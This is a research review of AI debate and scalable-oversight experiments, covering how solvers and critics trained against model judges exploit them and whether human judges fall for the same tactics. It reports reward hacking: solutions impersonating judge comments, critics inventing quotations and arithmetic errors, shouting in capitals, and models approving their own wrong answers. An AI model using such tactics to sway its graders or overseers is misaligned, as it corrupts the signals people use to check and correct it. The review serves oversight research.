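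The critique does much less to weaken the evidence on transfer. Regardless of why the models learned to sound right, they learned it from an automatic grader, and it worked on people who had access to the whole story. Those people had three minutes, which is far too short to read a story of about 5,000 tokens but long enough to look up a quotation.

In debate experiments, the grader normally can't see the story either, but the debaters can, and software checks their quotations. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had little text to quote and no quotation check, so inventing evidence was an obvious strategy. A debater with the wrong answer is more likely to quote a real passage selectively, and the study provides less evidence about whether training would make selective quotation more convincing to people.

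### Measuring changed minds

Two later studies measured whether people changed their opinions, which tests persuasion more directly than asking them to spot errors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models and state their opinions before and after. In part of the study, a reward model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The researchers had fine-tuned this reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind.

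Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select the best of N replies, rather than training the model's weights. They tested the same models on people with and without selection, a comparison missing from the debate experiments. On two open-weight Llama models, selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points. For the smaller one, the total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Across several commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from.

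Selecting for persuasiveness therefore also works on people when the model doing the selecting has learned from people's reactions, though the gain can be small. Conversations with selection also contained more factual claims, and across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

Training a model on data about what persuades people doesn't guarantee that it becomes more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 835 Americans. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than an earlier version trained on conspiracy texts. Further training it to favour whichever of two arguments had changed more minds added only 0.03. The study didn't use a model grader to supply the reward,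 so it doesn't test whether persuasiveness transfers from model to human judges.

The null result is also weak evidence. With about 167 people in each group, a difference of 0.03 is compatible with a true effect of around 0.2 in either direction. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in the same experiment, so the test may have been poor at detecting persuasion.

### What an opponent could change

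Kirchner and colleagues compare their game to consultancy because the verifier never sees a correct and an incorrect solution side by side. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments don't either. Consultants trained by Arnesen and colleagues seemed to learn habits that worked mainly on their own judge, but the Kirchner and Wen studies suggest that a model trained without an opponent can also learn habits that work on people.

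An opponent should be most useful against errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm. In the paint problem, an opponent only has to point out that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet. If a faulty program passes all of an evaluator's tests, an opponent could supply one input that makes it fail, and the evaluator could run the program on that input. Debate rewards the opponent for finding such errors, whereas the contractors and students had to find them alone and in limited time.

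Selective quotation is harder to expose, because the judge can't look up the surrounding passage. This may partly explain why replies added so little to judge accuracy in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues. Their debaters were also small models that may not have been good at rebuttal.

An opponent also can't fully replace retraining the verifier, because some exploits work on a judge whatever the opponent replies. Kirchner and colleagues could remove such exploits because they knew the answer to every problem. In debate, the corrections would have to come from another source, such as the continued human judging that Michael and colleagues planned.

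## Which weaknesses of model judges does debate training exploit?

Model judges tend to reward length, emphatic language and confident claims they haven't checked, and models trained against them learn to produce all three. In experiments from 2026, adding a critic largely stopped the model that wrote solutions from exploiting the judge, but the critic then found exploits of its own. The researchers tested these debaters only on model judges, so the results don't show which of the exploited weaknesses people share.

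### Biases the judge starts with

Khan and colleagues found four biases in the model judges they used for story debates. The judges preferred longer arguments, favoured answers in a particular position, were overconfident, and gave credit to quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

The researchers noticed model judges' preference for length when they had debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so it was unclear whether they were better. The researchers then ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, ratings rose with length.

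In the main experiments, debaters were asked for 100-word arguments, and arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 were rejected. The software generated three candidates for each argument it needed and truncated overlong ones only when too few met the limit. Without a limit, best-of-16 would partly have selected for length. The limit reduced the advantage of longer arguments but did not remove it, since one acceptable argument could still be twice as long as another.

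The judge read every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and its two verdicts were averaged to counter position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would then give each debater one win out of two. The debaters' prompts also didn't mention which position their answer would occupy, so the debaters couldn't adapt their arguments to it. Even without swapping, position bias would mostly add noise to a training reward, because a debater doesn't choose where its answer appears. Length is much easier to exploit because a debater controls how much it writes.

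Overconfidence is harder to correct. Khan and colleagues found that when swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the judge remained more than 98% confident 25% of the time. Taking a majority of several verdicts raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting cancels random errors, so the judge's errors in consultancy were probably systematic, and a consultant can learn in training to cause such errors. In his talk on debate research, Michael said that the judge had sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, a problem that led Arnesen and colleagues to tune their judge.

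The researchers tested the judge's trust in quotations by editing finished transcripts for 150 questions, relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. With the first judge prompt, accuracy stayed the same whichever side they edited, so the judge was ignoring the labels. With stricter instructions, accuracy rose when the wrong side lost its verified labels and fell when the correct side did. The stricter instructions fixed this weakness, but only because the researchers knew about it and had software that could check the quotations.

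### What a model learns without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues studied training that optimizes much harder against the judge. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress.

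The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The other model started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

In the baseline there was no critic, and the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that went to its solution. To see whether the votes still tracked correctness, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

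TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The researchers treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. Some invented figures for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, show why it is more informative than accuracy:

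| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 87% | 0.69 |
| Solver exploits the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 7 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 7% | 37% | 0.18 |

In the second row, the judge accepts nearly every solution and is still right 72% of the time, because most of them are correct. The MCC shows that its verdicts have become nearly useless.

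In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Its solutions began to include comments written as if by the judge or a critic, along with authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and claims that the problem was flawed. These impersonated comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

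Models that learn these tricks on some problems readily use them on others. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where a trick works could be enough to teach a model to use it generally.

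Which weakness does training find first? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a small model, no opponent, and judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. They multiplied how often the untrained model produced each kind of empty or evasive answer by how often the judge accepted it:

exposure = (responses per training step) × (share of responses of that kind) × (share of those the judge accepts)

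Suppose there are 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The debater should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only response in its group to earn a reward. This is worrying for debate, which is intended for hard questions. But the researchers had planted the tricks in the model by fine-tuning, because the original model produced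 them in just 19 of about 175,000 responses.

Some exploits work on more than one model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model was trained on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, again without an opponent. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 percentage points with the judge used in training, 15 points with a held-out judge from Google's Gemma family and 9 points with one from Meta's Llama family. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though acceptance required a unanimous verdict.

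The remedy that worked was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was assessing, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. But this judge could solve nearly all of the problems itself. The remedy would give less protection to the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which failed on a third of them, and even less to a judge of questions beyond its abilities.

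### What the critic changed

In the debate runs, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of the votes the solver lost. The same model trained as both solver and critic at once.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

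The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The judge's MCC also held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra 2 points, and they have a good case, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the run there.

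Some of the stability may have another cause. For the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly, which could delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless. Slower training wouldn't readily explain debate's higher peak, but the evidence for that peak is also weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings.

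The transcripts are more direct evidence that the critic mattered. Late in training, the solver no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, and the judge worked through the solution step by step instead of assessing it superficially.

Comparing solutions didn't have this effect on its own. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem, neither of which included criticism of the other. The solver exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. Arnesen and colleagues had found that most of debate's advantage in accuracy came from letting the judge compare two cases. These results are compatible because seeing both sides can help a judge evaluate the arguments it has now without stopping a model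 from learning new ways to appeal to it.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs. The judge's preference for length, which Khan and colleagues had measured in much older models, was enough to make the training fail.

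The remedy was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that increased the further a player exceeded it. The limit didn't apply to the solutions or to either player's hidden reasoning. Accuracy and training behaviour were similar at all three limits, but the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated the game. Even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge.

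Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them. Even with such a restriction, the critic used bold type and capital letters, called flaws catastrophic, and demanded that the judge reject the solution. It also complained about ambiguities in the wording of problems. These complaints occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

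The usual prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because the judge usually accepted a correct solution that the critic confirmed, and the critic then got almost no reward. A dubious objection might win a vote or two out of eight. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

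The critic also benefits from going second, because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. Giving the solver a rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

With this weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When allowed to reply, the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. Software could check a critic's quotations from a solution as it checks quotations from a story,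 which would stop invented quotations but not misleading objections.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained solvers and critics on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (under 600 words). The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the critic's behaviour resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw in their runs before they imposed word limits.

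A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as the invented figures in the MCC table illustrate. The judge has a similar MCC whether the solver or the critic is exploiting it. But when the solver is exploiting it, more than a quarter of the solutions the judge accepts are wrong, and training reinforces them. When the critic is exploiting it, the judge accepts few solutions but all of them are correct, so the solver still learns from good examples. A real critic would leave a noisier signal, because if its objections worked by emphasis alone, the judge would reject many correct solutions and still accept some wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the judge's verdicts need only be informative on average for the solver to improve.

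Kenton and colleagues saw something like this when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon ignored its instructions and tried to solve the problems correctly. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge continued to accept them. The judge's MCC was lower than in debates with ordinary prompts, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

The researchers are willing to tolerate some dishonesty from the critic, and they plan to discard it after training and give users only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They are still uneasy about the critic's exploits, since a word limit strict enough to contain them might also suppress a good objection.

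This makes the solver's habits more important than the critic's for transfer to human judges. Users will never see the critic's shouting if developers discard the critic, but people who audit the debates or use its objections to check an answer would. The same model also plays both roles, and the experiments didn't test whether the habits it learns as critic carry over to its other writing.

### When an objection helps the judge

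An untrained critic may be enough in some cases. Arcadia Alignment tested this with best-of-N selection, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both solver and critic. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model judged every pair. The researchers could then calculate what selection would do to either player without drawing new samples. If N drafts are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n picks the draft with rank k is:

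(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 drafts and best-of-10, the top draft has about an 18% chance of being selected. The calculation first favours critiques that lower the judge's confidence in a solution, then solutions that hold up best against those critiques. This method is closer to debate training than that of Khan and colleagues, who scored each argument against a dummy reply.

Selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles, although it had lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic helped on both programming and formal proofs, but selecting the most effective critiques added almost no further benefit. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. The main analysis included only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection got stronger, so a modest benefit from a better critic could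 easily have gone unnoticed.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. The results may differ because the solver can adapt more during training. Over thousands of updates, it can learn to get past a critic that never changes. Best-of-10 treats each question separately, so the solver can't learn a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. Its finding that the critic needn't be optimised may therefore not hold for full training.

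One of its examples shows what a winning critique can look like. A program is supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a network. In a simple case, a walker starts at a hub with two neighbours and has to visit both. The first step reaches one of them, the second returns to the hub, and reaching the other takes three more steps on average, so the average total is five. The program's formula wrongly gives six.

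A weak critique worked through this case, also got six, and wrongly concluded that the formula matched. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique of the same program got four, said this disproved the formula, and lowered the judge's estimate to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail in the case the critique chose. But the critique's figure of four was also wrong, and the judge, which answered in one word without written reasoning, accepted it. A critic that gave a wrong figure for a correct program might have been just as persuasive.

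*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when this kind of trust helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of the models. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

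In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's skill and the judge's checking, especially since both were lacking in the same two pairs.

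Even so, whether the judge checks objections helps explain the results from training. If it does, a critic can win reliably only by finding real errors, so the solver has to avoid making them. Inventing an error works as well as finding one, and is much easier, when the judge accepts objections without checking. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic apparently had difficulty winning honestly. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

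Another option is to stop rewarding the critic for persuasion. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that a piece of writing or code probably fails, and an external validator checks whether it does. If the validator is reliable, the critic gets no reward for inventing a flaw. Developers can also retrain the judge as new tricks appear, as Kirchner and colleagues did. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) did this while training a model to write abstracts for grant proposals, and new features of the writing fooled the judge only briefly before it adapted. The method in that paper requires a supply of good examples, and a validator requires something it can check. Developers may have neither for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

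## Do people fall for what works on model judges?

People fall for some of what works on model judges. In the one study that showed the same manipulated debates to people and models, rhetoric that swayed at least one model judge also swayed people, though apparently less. The evidence on specific weaknesses is thinner. People may share models' preference for longer arguments, but they seem less overconfident than models and less ready to believe a consultant who has no opponent. The crudest exploits, such as comments that impersonate the judge, probably work only on models, but nobody appears to have tried them on people.

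### Detective debates with planted rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had blamed. Each side recounted the facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts freely but not invent any, and the judge read only the debate.

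The researchers generated one plain debate per story. They then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: the debater picks one fact from its opening and measures all later evidence against it.
- Verbosity: the debater adds a second supporting reason, with more facts and explanation.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
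- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.

They applied each technique to each side in two versions, producing 64 manipulated debates alongside four plain ones. They manipulated the side accusing the culprit as often as the other side, so a shift towards the manipulated side can't come from people finding the truth.

Six models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged the debates before any person saw them. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if, compared with the models' verdicts on the plain debate, at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. They regenerated the debates that failed. Then 369 people recruited online judged one debate each, and four or five people judged a typical manipulated debate.

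The main result is roughly this quantity:

shift = ½ × (share choosing the first speaker when the first speaker is manipulated − share choosing the first speaker when the second speaker is manipulated)

The two shares were 67% and 50%, so the shift was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A shift of this size would raise a debater's win rate from 50% to 58.6%, a gain of about 60 Elo points.

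Liu and colleagues had planned to test whether people and models differ as judges, but they left that comparison out of the paper. They considered it less important once they saw that debates screened on models had moved people in the same direction. They did publish every model's verdict, though, so the same shift can be calculated for the six models:

| Technique | Shift among the six models (points) | Shift among people (points) | 95% interval for people |
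|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 27 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 26 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 24 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 24 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four | 25 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The models moved about three times as far as people, but the screening guarantees most of the models' shift. Because at least one of the six models had to switch, the shift couldn't be lower than 17 points. In 38 of the 64 manipulated debates, exactly one model switched. Each model judged each debate only once, so a nearly undecided model could have switched by chance, and every regenerated debate gave it another opportunity to do so. Six models that weren't used in the screening might have moved much less than 25 points, so the table doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate.

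It also can't rank the techniques, because none of the four had a statistically significant effect on people by itself and the differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.96).

### What the screening leaves out

The experiment shows that manipulations chosen for their effect on models can move people. It doesn't show that a model's reaction predicts a person's, because people never saw the manipulations that failed on models. Those might also have moved people by 8.6 points, in which case the screening gave no information about how people would react. Or they might have moved nobody, in which case the screening was very informative.

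Researchers could get a hint from the released data by comparing the debates that moved one model with those that moved several. But with so few readers per debate, a difference of less than about 12 points would be hard to tell from chance.

Liu and colleagues also told the debaters which techniques to use, and they acknowledge that they didn't study whether models learn such techniques in training. A debater trained against a model judge will learn whatever that judge rewards, which may include habits that researchers wouldn't anticipate. Still, the result suggests that training on human verdicts would also reward some of the four techniques.

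If the aim is to assess debate, a more serious problem is that the opponent never reacted to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote a debater's speeches but left the other side's turns unchanged. A debater could therefore misrepresent its opponent unchallenged, and the extra reason in the verbose debates went unanswered. The case for debate relies on opponents pointing such things out, which they couldn't do in this experiment.

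The screening may also have the opposite effect. A model judge graded the quality of each debate, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30, even when one of them was committing fallacies. This probably filtered out clumsy fallacies, so people saw only the ones good enough to pass a model's grading.

The judges were easy to sway for other reasons. They were right only about half the time, compared with 88% for the judges in Khan and colleagues' main test. They were online workers paid for 15 minutes, and the software let them finish reading after 61 to 83 seconds, depending on the debate. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for a week and dropped the careless ones. Rhetoric probably matters most when the evidence doesn't settle the question, so the shift might be smaller in debates with decisive quotations.

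In the plain debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker. Manipulating the first speaker's turns should have raised that share, but it fell to 67%. Manipulating the second speaker's turns lowered it to 50%, so the whole effect, measured against the plain debates, comes from the second speaker. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, and this pattern may be due to chance, but it is another reason not to rely much on the exact size of the effect.

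### Length, jargon and bad logic

A bias toward longer arguments is the best-documented weakness of model judges, and the evidence that people share it is suggestive at most. In the batch that began on 30 November 2023, Khan and colleagues showed people some debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words and others with arguments of 300 to 350 words. People's accuracy was in the same range as in the other batches. But both debaters had to meet the same limits, so the batch could test whether long debates confuse people but not whether the longer side tends to win.

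The judges' survey has the same limitation. Of the 16 people who answered, nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Seven said more than three rounds would have been useful. These people wanted more material from both sides, which doesn't mean they sided with whichever debater wrote more.

The estimate of 11.1 points for verbosity is the most direct evidence, and it narrowly misses significance even before any correction for testing four techniques (p = 0.052). It also mixes length with content, because the verbose debaters gave a second reason and more facts instead of padding their speeches. A sensible judge should be somewhat more convinced by two reasons than by one, especially if nobody answers the second. An experiment that added only empty words would be a better test of length. Those words might well persuade people, but nobody has shown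 that they would.

The anchoring condition may not test an exploit either. The debater was told to keep returning to one central fact while answering opposing evidence and not looking stubborn. Many people would call that a well-organised argument, and it could persuade both people and models for that reason.

Jargon and fallacies are clearer cases, because neither gives the judge any reason to change their mind. Kenton and colleagues saw authoritative language emerge when they trained a model against a model judge without a critic, so a similar effect in people would matter for transfer. The estimates for both techniques favour the manipulated side by about 7 points, but the intervals run from a small effect in the opposite direction to an effect of about 18 points. Pooling them with the other two techniques makes the overall result significant, but the pooled figure can't show that jargon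 or fallacies contributed.

Models may be worse than people at following logic in a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 debates on logic problems in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge tested, chose the wrong answer. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. In the study by Khan and colleagues, invalid logic almost never caused the human judges' mistakes. But the comparison is rough, because the debates in that study were about stories, where a judge mostly has to weigh quotations, and people might do just as badly as the model on the logic problems.

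The same paper looks at 12 of the judge's mistakes on questions about common misconceptions. In two that seem more like mistakes people make, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater got it to focus on only part of the question. Inattention also contributed to a quarter of people's wrong verdicts in debates.

### Speaking order and confidence

Khan and colleagues found little position bias in people who judged debates, about as much as in GPT-4-Turbo and much less than in GPT-3.5-Turbo. People showed more of this bias when they had to choose between the two answers without reading any arguments, presumably because they had little else to base their choice on.

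Liu and colleagues report a much stronger effect, which they interpret as an advantage for the first speaker. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second (p < 0.001).

That conclusion isn't safe, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The true accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the story about the quarterback to 29% on the one about the briefcase, and those two stories differ in many ways besides speaking order. Swapping the order within each story would have separated its effect from the differences between stories.

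In the plain debates, people and models tended to choose opposite speakers on the same texts. 71% of people chose the first speaker, but the six models did so in only nine of their 24 verdicts. People may favour the first speaker and models the second. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. With only four stories, it is equally possible that people and models found different suspects suspicious.

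Model and human judges differ more clearly in overconfidence, at least with trained judges. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence on the same transcripts that people had judged. The model was consistently overconfident, while people tended to be underconfident. This matters for transfer when the judge's confidence is the reward, because what makes an overconfident model nearly certain may not change a person's mind.

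Other groups of people are less well calibrated. In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confidence was informative in Carro and colleagues' debates about little-known science and technology, where people were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer who wants people to check a model judge should probably measure how well calibrated those people are before relying on their stated confidence.

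### Exploits that people probably don't share

Some weaknesses of model judges depend on how a language model reads. These probably include vulnerability to the declarations of victory that misled an untuned GPT-4-Turbo and to the impersonated comments that Kenton and colleagues' solver wrote. A model receives the whole transcript as one stream of text and can lose track of who wrote which part. People usually read a debate in an interface that separates the speakers, so they would see that the debater had written the comment. Without such an interface, some people might be fooled too.

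Some model graders also approve empty or malformed answers, which people would presumably reject, but Lyu and colleagues studied this with model judges only.

The critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws are harder to classify. Many readers would find them off-putting, but others might take them as a sign that something is seriously wrong. Kenton and colleagues didn't show the critiques to people. How people react matters because the critic kept using capitals even under a word limit.

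Models also seem much more likely than people to believe a consultant who has no opponent and to ignore the labels on quotations. The evidence on labels is indirect, because Khan and colleagues never ran their relabelling test on people. They attributed 3% of people's wrong verdicts in consultancy partly to an honest consultant's use of unverified quotations. In those few cases, people seem to have noticed the label and held it against the consultant.

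People can still fall for invented evidence if nothing marks it as invented. After Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval from automatic graders, the models' invented evidence became more plausible, and people accepted more of their wrong answers. So the difference between human and model judges may depend more on what tools they have than on how gullible they are.

### Do people notice?

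The detective debates give some idea of how often people recognise a manipulation, which they could then discount. After choosing a side, each judge answered questions about biased debating. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed biased debating, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% correctly named the technique.

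People who correctly identified the biased debater had sided with that debater less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. But the questions about bias came after the verdict, so rejecting a debater's case could instead have made people readier to call that debater biased. Those who identified the biased debater were also no more accurate about the culprit than the others.

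Neither familiarity with the technique nor attention to physical evidence protected people from manipulation. Overall, people who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason. In the story about a stolen necklace, for example, a guest's heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief, while an innocent colonel's baggy suit offered somewhere to hide it. But in the manipulated debates, people who cited physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time. Debaters can use jargon or anchoring with good evidence as easily as with bad evidence.

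Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to discount a technique that they meet repeatedly.

### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

Occasional random mistakes by a judge are less of a problem in debate training than consistent ones. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debate is vulnerable when the judge's errors are systematic, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris is a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body.

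Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of the points that come up in debates. If the errors are random, a debater with the wrong answer can do little to cause one, and will win about 5% of debates decided by a single point. Now suppose the judge is always wrong about one kind of point, which makes up 5% of the points that ordinarily come up. A debater that can steer every debate to that kind of point will win nearly every time. A test on ordinary debates would put the judge's accuracy at 95% in both cases.

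The argument applies to both human and model judges. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in people. A debater trained against a model judge will find that model's blind spots first, and its gain will transfer to people only where they share those blind spots.

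The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats human judgement as a source of random answers that a larger procedure can consult. The procedure can overcome noise in people's answers by asking enough times, but if the answers are systematically wrong, asking again only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The post therefore requires the whole procedure to be safe despite such errors, including its choices about when to consult people and how to train them.

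Voudouris proposes a partial remedy: having a jury of people oversee each debate. According to Carro and colleagues, a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), also argues on theoretical grounds that juries could help. Carro and colleagues have since tested juries of people and of models.

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If each of 11 jurors has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only 8% of the time. But Voudouris warns that a jury can amplify an error that its members share. In the detective debates, people sided with the manipulated debater 58.6% of the time. If that rate held in every debate and the jurors voted independently, a majority of 11 would side with the manipulated debater 72% of the time, raising the advantage over an even split from 8.6 points to 22. The rate differs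 between debates, so the true figure would be different, but voting can't remove a bias that most jurors have.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much a jury reduces error. If K jurors each have error rate ε, and the correlation between any two jurors' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the jury's error = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With three jurors, the variance falls to a third of a single juror's if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't fall at all if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). The best models in the study shared most of their mistakes, and the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. Zhou found the same problem under optimisation pressure, where a unanimous panel from three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

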